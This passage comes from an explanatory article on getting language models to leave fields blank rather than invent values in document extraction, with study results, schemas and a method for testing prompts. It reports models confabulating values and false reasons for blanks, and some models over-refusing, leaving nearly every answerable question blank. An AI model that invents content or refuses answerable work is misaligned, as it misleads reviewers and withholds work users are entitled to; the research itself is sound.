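The 7B model abstained about equally often with or without the examples, but the examples raised the share of its correct abstentions that came with the right reason from 5% to 80%. For the 32B model, that share rose from 54% to 91%. Abstaining and explaining why therefore seem to be separate abilities, and a model that does one may not do the other.

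The score doesn't distinguish a wrong explanation from a missing one. The 7B model may therefore have been able to give the reason but stopped after "I don't know" until the examples showed it a full reply. DeepSeek-V3's results suggest that finding the reason can be hard in itself. It correctly explained 86% of its abstentions overall. But on unanswerable biology questions, it abstained 72% of the time and gave the right reason only 4% of the time, while Qwen2.5-32B gave the right reason on 58% of those questions.

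Better explanations didn't reliably come with more accurate answers. With the examples, the 7B model's accuracy on the questions it still answered fell from about 71% to 67%, while the 32B model's rose from 81% to 83%.

Liang and colleagues also trained a 3B model with and without a reward for correct explanations. This comes close to varying only the demand for a reason, but it changes the model instead of the prompt. With the reward, the model left 68.1% of the unanswerable questions blank, up from 64.5%, but also 20.4% of the answerable ones, up from 17.2%. Blanks rose by about the same amount on both, so this doesn't support Ahmed's idea that having to give a reason discourages needless blanks. The remaining answers were somewhat more accurate, at about 72% against 68%, but a difference this small between two trained models could be chance.

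### Output formats that rule out a blank

People often use the recipe to extract values from documents for another program to read. The developer then supplies a schema, which lists the output fields and the kinds of value each can hold. If the payment field accepts only a whole number of days, the model can write 30, 45 or even 0, but it has no valid way to show that the number can't be determined from the contract. Some services also block any text that would break the schema as the model writes it, so the model can't explain the problem in prose either.

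A nullable field accepts either a number or null (an empty value), whereas the model can omit an optional field altogether. If a field is absent, the reader can't tell whether the model found no value or didn't look for one. It is safer to require every field but allow null values. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction when grading extractions. It counts an invention when the answer key has null and the model supplies a value, and an omission when the key has a value and the model omits the field.

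OpenAI's extraction template tells the model to return null for any missing field except the party's name. It also tells the model to scan the source again for missed fields before replying, which may prevent some needless blanks, but it has no field for explaining why a value was left blank. The prompt in *VAREX* (2026), a test of document extraction, also calls for null when a field is missing. Every model gets the same wording, so the results can't show how much that instruction helps.

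*SO-Bench* (2025), which tests extraction from images, has riskier instructions for required fields that a model can't fill. The model should use the schema's default value if there is one, or the first option if the field has a fixed list. If a contract form's payment options began with "net 30", a missing payment term would be recorded as "net 30", with nothing to mark it as a placeholder.

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) ran a controlled test of how the answer format affects confabulation. He gave 13 models social media posts with their like and reply counts but not the text of any reply, then asked how people had reacted. The models answered in prose, in a schema that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, or in a schema that required a value in every field. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

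| Model | Prose | Blanks allowed | Values required |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which always invented a reaction when it couldn't abstain and almost never did when it could. Haiku's 0% is less useful than it looks, because the model refused to use the required schema and replied in prose, which would break most programs. Opus usually did the same.

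Usman concludes that the form itself causes models to invent content. That explanation fits GPT-5.5 much better than Sonnet or Llama, which also invented reactions in prose. Some models also don't leave blanks even when allowed to. When Usman enforced a schema that permitted blanks, five small open models never left the overall sentiment, the main themes or the sample reaction blank in about 200 trials.

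In a smaller trial, he added an instruction not to infer sentiment. GPT-5.5 still invented a reaction every time when the schema required a value, so such an instruction may have no effect if the schema contradicts it.

A second test used support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed. When values were required, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment in all 20 cases, for example inferring "frustrated" from a high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented no quotations, because the quotation field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available." The claim in the paper's abstract that GPT-5.5 quoted customers it never heard doesn't match these counts. When the transcript was present, all four models in this comparison filled in every field correctly, so they weren't just avoiding the task.

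The inputs were artificial, and Usman tested neither contracts nor a separate field for a reason. But on some tickets, Claude Opus 4.8 returned a short record with the status "insufficient data" and an unprompted reason field instead of following the required schema. A program could read this record if its developer had planned for it.

### One contract with two payment terms

Suppose page 8 of a supply contract makes invoices payable within 30 days, while an order form on page 14 makes them payable within 45. The order form isn't an amendment, and neither document states which one prevails. If the schema accepts only a number, the model has to choose one, and either will look like the agreed term. A nullable field lets the model return null, but it would also return null for a contract with no payment term, and three more fields are added to distinguish the two cases.

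| Field | What it accepts | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | quoted passages with page numbers | "payable within 30 days" (p. 8); "payable within 45 days" (p. 14) |
| Status | extracted, inferred, missing or conflicting | conflicting |
| Payment days | a whole number or null | null |
| Reason | one sentence or null | The contract and the order form give different periods, and neither states which prevails. |

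The evidence comes first so that it can influence the value. Anthropic recommends a similar order for documents of more than about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Claude first copies the relevant passages word for word, or states that it found none, and then works only from those passages. These fields also let a program reject a null without a reason or a number without a supporting passage.

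None of this guarantees that the model will leave the value blank. In tests by Madhusudhan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually answered when documents contradicted themselves. The prompt should therefore list conflicting passages as a reason for a blank.

Extra fields also make the output longer, which can be a problem. Ferguson and colleagues gave six models financial reports and a schema with 369 fields, and no model returned valid output for any report. Adding evidence, a status and a reason to every field would bring the total to 1,476. For a form that large, it would be better to ask for one list with entries only for the blank fields.

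They also compared putting the schema in the prompt with having the service enforce it. On credit agreements, enforcement lowered the share of fields GPT-5 got right from 86.9% to 70.0%, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better with it. They don't report how often models filled a field that should have been null, so their results can't show whether enforcement makes models invent more values.

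### Labeling values as extracted or inferred

The status field also holds the labels from the last part of Ahmed's recipe. A value marked as extracted needs an exact quotation and its location, while one marked as inferred needs an explanation of what the model based it on. Ahmed has found that many values look extracted but aren't, such as a renewal date that is "probably one year from signing" or a vendor's name taken from a page header instead of the clause that defines the parties. Many of these values are correct, so spot checks tend to pass them. He sends every inferred value in a critical field to a person.

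Some values fit both labels. If the supply contract stated that the order form prevails, the number 45 would be on the page, but choosing it over 30 would take a further step. The prompt writer has to decide how to label such cases, or similar contracts may get different labels. Ahmed doesn't report how often his models label values correctly. A model that confuses a guess with text from the contract will presumably mark it as extracted, and that value will then skip the review.

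### What practitioners' reports can show

Ahmed's experience shows how harmful invention can be. In spring 2026, the number of his website's pages in Google's index fell from around 7,000 to about 1,700. While looking for the cause, he found 36 AI-generated news articles that contained invented statistics, and 30 of the sources they cited led to error pages. He withdrew all 36 articles.

Ahmed counted the failures but gives no counts for the remedy. He reports that his rules changed "confident and wrong" output into output that marks what is unknown, with a "small residual error rate" on the hardest documents, but he doesn't give that rate or compare the rules with another prompt on the same files. The University of Maryland course note, which reported little success with asking for "NA", has no counts either, so we can't tell from these two sources which result is typical.

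Ahmed encourages readers to run ten documents through their old prompt and the new one, then count the hidden errors in the old output and the flagged blanks in the new. This comparison would favor almost any prompt that produces blanks, because it doesn't count the errors that remain in the new output or the correct values that the blanks replaced.

He also says he now resolves 4 flagged fields instead of checking all 50. That saves time, but it is only safe if the other 46 contain few errors. He still has a person check the critical fields.

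### When the reason is itself confabulated

A model can invent a reason for a blank as easily as it can invent a value. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models 1,000 logic problems whose answers were all either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for about a third of the problems. The researchers then asked whether the reason was the model's own inability or that the problem had no answer, and the models chose the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases.

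That reason was false every time, since every problem had an answer. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the models got about 66% of the same problems right. Ling and colleagues take this to mean that the models could have answered. But guessing alone would give 50%, so the models could probably solve only about a third of the problems. For most of the rest, an honest reason would have been that the model couldn't work out the answer. The models chose between only two reasons, after the fact, so they might do better if they gave a reason in their own words.

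The same mistake on a contract could mislead a reviewer. If the model misses the payment clause and gives the reason "The contract doesn't specify a payment term," that reads like a finding about the contract. A reviewer who believes it may stop looking, whereas a bare blank might have prompted a search.

Quotations make some of these reasons easy to check. A program can search the document for each quoted passage, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks, and flag any it can't find. In a scanned document, a misread character can prevent a match, so a person should look before calling the quotation invented. Some commercial services make this check easier by linking each value to its source. *ExtractBench* (2026), a different test from Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, used a service that marks the position of individual words on the page.

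A match proves that the passage exists, but the passage may not support the value. The outdated "net 30" in Ahmed's vendor agreement would have passed this check with an accurate quotation and page number.

A claim that two passages conflict is the easiest to verify, because the reader can compare them directly. It is harder to verify that something is missing, since the model has no passage to quote, but a program can at least search the document for words such as "payment", "invoice" and "days", and send the blank to a reviewer along with any passages it finds.

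## Why the same prompt works differently on different models

Given the same prompt, one model may leave blanks mainly where it would have been wrong, another may stop answering, and a third may answer as it did before. The table lists six tests in which several models received the same instruction.

| Test | Instruction | How the models responded |
|---|---|---|
| *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs* | leave a blank when uncertain | Llama-405B and Qwen-72B were the most selective, while the GPT-oss models weren't clearly selective |
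| Zong and colleagues | say "I don't know" if you don't | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama-3-8B 0.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | penalties of up to 100 | all ten models kept answering |
| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | 0 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 42% of questions, GPT-4o 7% |
| Kalai and colleagues | credit for blanks, equivalent to a penalty of 1 | Grok 4 gained 0.20 points per question, Gemini 3 Pro 0.03 |
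| *Honesty over Accuracy* | penalty of 100, science questions | GPT-4o's blanks rose from 5% to 21% and DeepSeek-Chat's from 2% to 11% |

Knowing who developed a model does little to predict how it will respond to these prompts. Meta's Llama-405B was among the most selective models in the first test, while Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering in the second. In *ConfQA* (2025), Meta researchers told Llama-3.1-70B to answer only if it was confident, and its behavior hardly changed. The three tests used different wording and questions, so model size may not explain the different results.

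Even a single model's result on one test may not carry over to another. GPT-4o left 21% of GPQA's science questions blank in the last test in the table, but only 7% in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, where the rule gave it nothing to gain by answering.

Models differ in at least five ways that could affect how they respond to the same prompt: how much they have learned about the subject, how well their confidence tracks their errors, how readily they abstain by default, how closely they follow instructions, and what their training rewarded. Training is the only one that researchers have tested by changing the model itself and measuring how its abstention changed. The evidence for the other four is mostly indirect.

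### Knowledge of the subject

The same prompt can affect a model quite differently when the questions change. With the plain "I don't know" instruction, GPT-5 mini was fairly selective about which PopQA questions it left blank. On SimpleQA-Verified, which was much harder for it, the instruction cut wrong answers by 85% but also cut right answers by 77%, which is close to the effect of leaving blanks at random.

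*Honesty over Accuracy* reports a similar contrast between two multiple-choice tests with the same format. None of its 11 models left any of the 1,273 medical questions in MedQA blank, even at a penalty of 100, but several left blanks on GPQA, a science test. The models' accuracy was 64% to 94% on MedQA and only 24% to 74% on GPQA. The researchers suggest that harder questions may make uncertainty more noticeable to a model, but the two tests also differ in subject.

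These comparisons show that a model's response depends on the questions, but not that knowledge explains the differences between models. Llama-3-8B got about 30% of PopQA right when the prompt just asked for an answer, so a lack of knowledge could justify leaving about 70% of the questions blank, but it left 99.8% blank.

### How well confidence tracks errors

*ConfQA* asked six models to report a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Higher confidence usually went with higher accuracy, but the models overstated their confidence. On CRAG, a set of simple and more complex factual questions, Llama-3.1-70B was right only 33% of the time when it reported a confidence of 80%. A model this overconfident will often still answer when a prompt tells it to answer only if confident.

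Within a model series, the smaller model was usually more confident. If this also holds for Llama-3-8B, overconfidence can't explain why it stopped answering, since an overconfident model should answer too often.

Models may also contain better information about what they know than their stated confidence conveys. When researchers asked each question 20 times, the frequency of the most common answer matched accuracy better than stated confidence did, although asking 20 times is too expensive for most uses.

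Training can make a model's confidence less accurate or more accurate. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, describes an experiment with a model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, made the model's confidence less accurate. Adding a penalty for the gap between the model's stated confidence and whether it was right cut the calibration error by up to 90%, without making its answers less accurate.

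A model with a better signal won't necessarily use it. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained a model with the same kind of confidence reward on competition mathematics, then used code to blank every answer below the required confidence. At a penalty of 10, which requires 91% confidence, wrong answers fell from 11.3% of all questions to 2.6%, but right answers fell from 88.7% to 42.7%. The confidence figures were informative enough to remove most errors, but using them also removed more than half of the right answers. Because code made the decision, the result doesn't show whether the model would have followed the same rule in a prompt.

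Experiments have shown that training affects the quality of the signal. Differences in the signal could plausibly explain why models respond differently to the same prompt, but no experiment here isolates that effect.

### Default abstention and following instructions

A model's default abstention rate is a poor guide to how it will respond to a prompt that rewards or allows leaving a blank. GPT-5 mini and Llama-3-8B both left less than 4% of PopQA questions blank by default, but only Llama stopped answering almost entirely when the prompt allowed "I don't know". Among the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest default rate and gained least from the scoring rule, but Claude Opus 4.5, which had by far the highest default rate, gained less than Grok 4 and GPT-5.

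A prompt can add little if the model already leaves many questions blank. In *ConfQA*, Llama-3.1-70B left 44% of SimpleQA questions blank by default and 48% when told to answer only if confident.

The effect of instruction-following is harder to determine, partly because failures to follow the prompt could produce opposite results. A model that ignores the instruction will keep answering, while one that acts on "say 'I don't know'" but overlooks the condition attached to it will stop. Overlooking the condition could explain why Llama-3-8B almost stopped answering, and why Llama-3.1-8B, in the tests by Ling and colleagues, answered "Unknown" to every problem after the prompt suggested that answer. But a model could also stop answering because it is bad at estimating which questions it can answer correctly.

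*Honesty over Accuracy* gives an example of a model that answered even after concluding that it was safer not to. DeepSeek-V3 faced a penalty of 5 on a problem about two people's salaries. It noted that the problem gave the size of only one person's raise, concluded that "I don't know" was the safest reply, and wrote that reply in the required format. It then considered what it would say if forced to choose, and gave $99,076.92 as its final answer. The researchers count this as wrong, although it is the correct total if both people got the same percentage raise.

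A general inability to follow scoring rules probably doesn't explain cases like this, since the three models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* applied the rules almost perfectly to boxes that might contain a prize. Researchers could test the role of instruction-following properly by comparing many models' scores on general instruction-following tests with their responses to one abstention prompt, using questions that are equally hard for each model.

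### Training a model to use the instruction

*ConfQA* provides the clearest evidence that training matters. It tested Llama-3.1-70B on simple questions from DBpedia, a public database of facts, then trained the model to give the correct answer to the questions it had got right and to say it was unsure about the rest. The training prompt included the instruction "answer only if you are confident", and 3,000 questions were enough for the training.

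They then tested the original and the trained model with and without the instruction. Each cell in the table gives the share of all questions before and after they added the instruction.

| Questions | Original: right | Original: wrong | Trained: right | Trained: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 52.0% → 47.0% | 26.0% → 26.2% | 49.9% → 31.5% | 17.5% → 5.2% |
| IMDb (films) | 44.8% → 40.7% | 21.0% → 23.2% | 43.0% → 32.5% | 16.0% → 4.2% |
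| SimpleQA | 20.0% → 16.8% | 35.9% → 35.2% | 17.3% → 4.9% | 26.8% → 2.1% |
| CRAG | 58.7% → 57.5% | 25.7% → 20.2% | 57.0% → 39.4% | 23.4% → 4.4% |

In the original model, the instruction noticeably reduced errors only on CRAG, and on the other three sets it mostly removed right answers. In the trained model, it cut errors by at least 70% on every set. The paper's abstract reports confabulation below 5% with the instruction and 15% to 25% without it, which is close to the figures in the table. Training alone therefore reduced confabulation much less than training and the instruction together.

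Despite the improvement, the trained model left 93% of SimpleQA questions blank when given the instruction, and 30% of its few answers were still wrong. The result on CRAG is more useful. Under Ahmed's rule of 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −3 for a wrong answer, the original model with the instruction would score about −3 points per 100 questions, and the trained model about +26.

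The training questions came only from DBpedia, but the model also became more selective on the other three sets. It probably already had some signal of which questions it could answer correctly and learned from the training to use that signal when the prompt included the instruction. The 3,000 training questions were unrelated to those sets, so they can't have taught it most of the relevant facts.

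What the training examples teach also matters. The researchers compared other trained versions of the same model, all apparently with the instruction in the test prompt. One version learned the correct answer to every question, including those the model had got wrong. Another learned to say it was unsure, but from MMLU's exam questions instead of simple facts.

| Training | DBpedia: right | DBpedia: wrong | DBpedia: blank | CRAG: right | CRAG: wrong | CRAG: blank |
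|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 26.2% | 26.8% | 57.5% | 20.2% | 22.3% |
| "Unsure" after errors, simple facts | 31.5% | 5.2% | 63.3% | 39.4% | 4.4% | 56.2% |
| "Unsure" after errors, exam questions | 8.2% | 2.0% | 89.8% | 7.0% | 0.3% | 92.7% |
| Correct answer to every question | 48.0% | 49.2% | 2.8% | 53.7% | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The same model became selective, nearly silent or more willing to guess, depending on its training. The researchers suspect that the exam questions lowered the model's confidence in general because they mix facts with many kinds of skill. The result in the last row fits earlier findings that teaching a model new facts at this stage makes it more likely to invent others.

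This shows that differences in training alone can produce all three outcomes, with the same starting model and the same instruction. It doesn't prove that training explains the differences between commercial models, whose developers don't disclose exactly what they reward.

### Training with real penalties

*Honesty over Accuracy* uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer is right. Normally, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. The researchers' version, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 0 for "I don't know" and subtracts points for an error. They trained a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

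The table covers a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on hard competition mathematics and one with 1.7 billion on questions from medical entrance exams.

| Penalty in training | Mathematics: blank | Mathematics: error rate among answers | Medicine: blank | Medicine: error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 11.4% | 0.0% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 6.7% | 46.2% | 40.7% |
| 2 | 8.2% | 6.6% | 78.9% | 24.5% |
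| 5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 92.8% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 34.4% | 4.2% | 99.6% | not reported |

As the penalty rose, these models answered fewer questions and made fewer errors among the answers they gave, as theory predicts. The same penalty had a much larger effect on the medical model, which had started out wrong half the time. A penalty of 5 makes answering worthwhile only above 83% confidence, so it makes sense for that model to leave most questions blank.

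On logic puzzles, copies trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 gave wrong answers less than 2% of the time. They left 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles blank and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. A copy trained with a penalty of 20 left everything blank.

Training one model to follow whatever penalty is given in the prompt was much harder. The researchers trained it on prompts that each included a penalty chosen at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The resulting model abstained more when the penalty was higher, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the full range, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies.

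A model can earn a reasonable score in this kind of training while ignoring the penalty stated in the prompt. Its average reward is then the same as under a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five penalties. The researchers trained another copy with that fixed penalty, and it did slightly better than the model whose prompt stated the penalty.

This test directly examines whether training can make a model sensitive to a stated penalty, and so far the effect is small. That makes it less surprising that models not known to have had such training often ignore stated penalties. However, the test covers only one small model and one training method, and a different method might work better.

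### Training that leads to silence

Small differences in reward can also push a model to always answer or always abstain. In one experiment in *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and lost a fixed number of points for an error.

Before this training, about 70% of the model's answers to the training problems were right. With a penalty L, answering every problem would therefore earn an average of 0.70 − 0.30L points per problem, which is positive when L is below about 2.3 and negative above that. The table shows how the model behaved on new problems after 100 training steps.

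| Penalty in training | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1% and 3% blank in two runs |
| 1.9 | 3% blank |
| 2.9 | 94% answered |
| 9.4 | at least 99% blank in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model left blank even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which an ideal test-taker would have kept answering. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that score above their average. When wrong answers are common and the penalty is high, it reinforces "I don't know" on many problems, and the model seems to start giving that response on problems it can solve.

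With a penalty of 2.9 points for a wrong answer, answering should have lost points at first, but the model kept answering because its accuracy on the training problems rose above the 75% needed to break even within 40 steps. With a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy and reached only 77% to 80% before it stopped answering. Whether a model stops answering can therefore depend on how quickly its accuracy improves during training, as well as on how accurate it was at the start.

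*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models the same training on medical questions. Before training, Granite-3.3-2B left 6.6% of questions blank and Qwen-3-4B left 7.3%. When a correct answer earned 1 point, an error −1 and a blank 0, training raised Granite's rate to 78% and Qwen's to 16%. When a blank earned 0.3 points, Granite left every question blank and Qwen left 41% blank.

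The models' different starting accuracies may explain this. Without the option to abstain, Granite was right 47% of the time and Qwen 68%. The first rule makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence and the second above 65%, so Granite's average accuracy was below both thresholds and Qwen's was above both. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the gap between 78% and 16% is too large to be due to chance alone.

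A model can learn to keep answering some questions even when the penalty for wrong answers is too high to justify answering at its average accuracy. The medical model in *Honesty over Accuracy* was right only half the time at first, but after training with a penalty of 2, it answered 21% of the questions and got about three-quarters of those right. Bottman and Oblomkov acknowledge that they tested only small models, in many cases with a single run.

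Such training can teach a model to abstain largely regardless of whether it knows the answer, but this doesn't show that Llama-3-8B stopped answering PopQA because of similar training.

### Recent models

Recent models also differ widely in how often they abstain without encouragement. In Kalai and colleagues' test without a scoring rule, abstention rates ranged from 1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 33% for Claude Opus 4.5.

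The figures for newer models come from the Arctic research questions that Wilcox and colleagues used. The table covers the version in which one option was correct, and its last two columns are estimates from the published scores. The prompt listed abstaining as an option, so the figures aren't quite default rates.

| Model | Blank | Wrong, all questions | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
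| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 3% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 20% | 40% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 19% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 38% | 40% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 42% | 42% |

The two OpenAI models are at opposite ends of the table, so a prompt that helps 5.6 Sol might do little for Astra except remove more correct answers.

Claude Sonnet 5 left almost half the questions blank, but its answers were no more reliable than those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, which left very few blank. Sonnet 5 may have been able to answer fewer questions correctly, or it may have been worse at selecting which ones to leave blank. We can't tell which without making the models guess on the questions they skipped.

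Experiments that compare prompts have used older models than these. Among Claude models, for example, Kalai and colleagues' test of a stated scoring rule used Opus 4.5, and Handler and colleagues' comparison of two medical prompts used Opus 4.7. The training experiments used Llama 3.1 and other small open models. Wilcox and colleagues tested Astra and Fable 5.1, but with only one prompt.

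## How to test such a prompt on your own model

Models respond very differently to the same wording, so the best evidence about a prompt is a test on the model and documents you intend to use. The test requires a few hundred questions with a reliable answer key, four versions of the prompt, and a decision about how heavily to penalize an error.

### Questions and the cost of an error

A good starting point is about 200 questions with known answers. For contracts, each question is one field in one document, and a person should write the answer key before seeing any of the model's output. The model needs to get enough questions wrong to give a precise estimate of error capture, the share of errors that the prompt turns into blanks. If the model makes only 10 errors and the prompt turns 5 of them into blanks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. Adding harder documents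 fixes this better than adding more easy ones.

Then add about 50 questions with no answer. You can make them by copying some of the documents and deleting the passage that gives the value, after checking that the value doesn't appear elsewhere. Include some conflicting passages too, and decide in advance whether the right output for each is a value or a blank. Score these questions separately from the answerable ones.

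It is best to choose the penalty before looking at any results, since it can change which prompt scores higher. Time is a convenient unit for setting it. If a correct value saves the 5 minutes someone would spend filling in a blank, and a wrong value adds 15 minutes of work compared with a blank, the penalty is 3 and the confidence threshold is 75%. Some fields may need their own penalty, because a wrong payment term may do far more harm than a wrong postal address.

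### Four versions of the prompt

Each version adds one step to the version before it. The wording here is for a penalty of 3.

| Version | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Neutral | only the task and the output format |
| Permission | "Leave a field blank if the value is missing, if passages conflict or if you are unsure." |
| Scoring rule | "A correct value earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong value −3. Answer only if you are at least 75% sure." |
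| Full recipe | "Give a one-sentence reason for each blank, and label each value as extracted or inferred." |

Everything else should stay the same, and all four should use an output format that accepts a blank. A small difference in format can have a larger effect than the points. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models on factual questions. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Someone who added the line and the scoring rule together could easily have attributed the extra abstention to the rule.

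You can check whether your model uses the number by also running the third version at penalties of 1 and 9, with the stated threshold changed to 50% and 90%. Coverage should fall as the penalty rises, and any question the model leaves blank at 1 should stay blank at 9. Without the extra line, Moon found inconsistent decisions on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the model. Random variation may explain some of these inconsistencies.

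### Running and grading the test

Each time the model leaves an answerable question blank, the tester should ask for its best guess in a follow-up message, not in the original prompt. Questions with no answer don't need a guess.

The guess may differ from the answer under the neutral prompt, so it is best to calculate the targeting score twice, once with the forced guesses and once with the neutral answers. The choice can matter a lot. Moon estimated that the models withheld about 7 more correct answers per 100 blanks than a ranking by confidence would have, but this became 1 or 15 under two other ways of handling answers that changed between prompts.

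It is best to decide what counts as a blank before grading. In Moon's tests of one model, a language model grader classed 20% of replies as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence found only 1%. Using a fixed marker such as null avoids most of this problem. If a language model does the grading, it helps to check a sample by hand without knowing which prompt produced each reply.

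It is best to run every version several times with the settings you will use in practice. Zong and colleagues asked each question only once in their main tests, but with settings that minimize random variation. Five runs of 200 questions still cover only 200 questions, so the uncertainty estimate should use each question's average across runs.

A simple way to get an interval for the difference between two prompts is to draw 200 questions at random from the 200 you tested, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference. After you repeat this 2,000 times, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval. Both prompts should be scored on the same draw each time, because a question that is hard under one will often be hard under the other.

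### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a model answers 200 answerable questions under the neutral prompt, getting 140 right and 60 wrong. Prompt A turns 30 of the wrong answers and 10 of the right ones into blanks. Prompt B turns 50 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones into blanks. No other answers change.

| | Neutral | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / blank | 140 / 60 / 0 | 130 / 30 / 40 | 70 / 10 / 120 |
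| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Error rate among answers | 30% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| Error capture | 0% | 50% | 83.3% |
| Correct-answer retention | 100% | 92.9% | 50% |
| Targeting score | 0 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Score at penalty 1 | 80 | 100 | 60 |
| Score at penalty 3 | −40 | 40 | 40 |
| Score at penalty 9 | −400 | −140 | −20 |

Prompt A is better at an error penalty of 1, the two tie at 3, and prompt B is better at 9. Prompt B gives 20 fewer errors than A but also 60 fewer correct answers, or three for each error avoided, so it is better only when the penalty for an error is more than three times the credit for a correct answer.

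At a penalty of 9, though, both prompts score worse than leaving every field blank, which scores 0. Prompt B falls below 0 once the penalty passes 7, and beyond that point it would be better to fill in the fields by hand than to use any of these prompts. The neutral prompt is best if the penalty is below one-third.

The targeting score doesn't account for the penalty for errors, so it favors prompt A whatever the penalty is. It is useful for checking whether a model leaves the right questions blank, but the point score at your own penalty should be the basis for choosing a prompt.

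Some of these differences could also be due to chance. At a penalty of 1, prompt A beats the neutral prompt by 20 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 32, so the improvement is probably real. The 0.10 difference between the targeting scores of A and B is less certain. Even in the most precise case, where B left blank every question that A did, the interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.24.

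### Signs that a prompt has failed

If the model leaves nearly everything blank, it will make few errors, but its targeting score will be close to zero. It may still be selective under another prompt. Llama-3-8B left almost all of PopQA blank under the plain "I don't know" instruction, and its targeting score was almost zero. A longer prompt from Zong and colleagues asked for a confidence figure, offered 0.4 points for a blank and added five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. With that prompt, the model answered 45% of the questions and its targeting score rose to 0.49, although about half of its answers were still wrong.

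Blanks on easy questions are harder to notice because the overall results can still look good. You can find them by counting how many of the questions the model got right in every neutral run are now left blank. If most of these blanks involve the same field, the instruction may be unclear about that field. For example, a ban on inference could lead the model to leave out every total it has to add up.

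If the number of blanks doesn't change, the model may be ignoring the instruction, as most did when Wang and colleagues raised the penalty. It may also have had little reason to abstain, so it helps to check the questions with no answer before deciding. If the model still invents values for those, offering credit for blanks may help. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 to 100, GPT-5 mini's error capture stayed at about 48%. When they instead raised the credit for a blank from 0.4 to 40 points, it rose to 78%, but correct-answer retention fell from 90% to 68%. When a blank earns 40 points and a correct answer earns 1, a model maximizing its score would leave every question blank, which GPT-5 mini didn't do.

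A model can leave the right answers blank and still give the wrong reasons. It may write "The document does not specify this value" for every blank, whether the value is missing, contradictory or merely hard to find. This is easy to check with the test set, because that sentence is false for an answerable question, and the reason should identify the conflict when passages disagree. Counting correct reasons separately from correct blanks will show how often this happens.

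### When code should apply the threshold

Code is worth trying when the model states higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones but doesn't leave blanks accordingly. You can check its stated confidence by asking for an answer and a confidence figure on every question, then comparing accuracy at different confidence levels.

Asking a model for its confidence can change how often it abstains. When Zong and colleagues removed that request from their longer prompt, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%. A prompt therefore needs to be retested whenever a confidence question is added or removed.

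Models often overstate their confidence, so the threshold that the penalty implies may be too low, and it is safer to choose one using labeled data. You can try several thresholds on one set of questions, keep the one that scores best at your penalty, and measure its performance on a second set that you didn't use to choose it. Its score on the first set will usually be too high, because the best of many thresholds will have scored well partly by luck.

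Zong and colleagues used a stricter method. They set a target error rate and tried 101 confidence cut-offs on a fifth of PopQA. For each cut-off, they calculated an upper limit on the true error rate, raised to allow for having tried so many, and chose the most permissive cut-off whose limit met the target. An ordinary 95% interval wouldn't be enough because it covers a single cut-off fixed in advance. With a 30% target, they chose a cut-off of 74% confidence for GPT-5 mini under their longer prompt. On the remaining questions, this kept 43% of the answers, of which 24% were wrong. With a 10% target, no cut-off qualified, so the method would have left everything blank.

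The questions used to set the cut-off should resemble those the model will face. Moon adjusted models' confidence using trivia questions and then applied a 75% threshold to the more obscure facts in PopQA. The result was worse than leaving every answer blank. A cut-off chosen on short, tidy contracts could fail in the same way on long ones with amendments.

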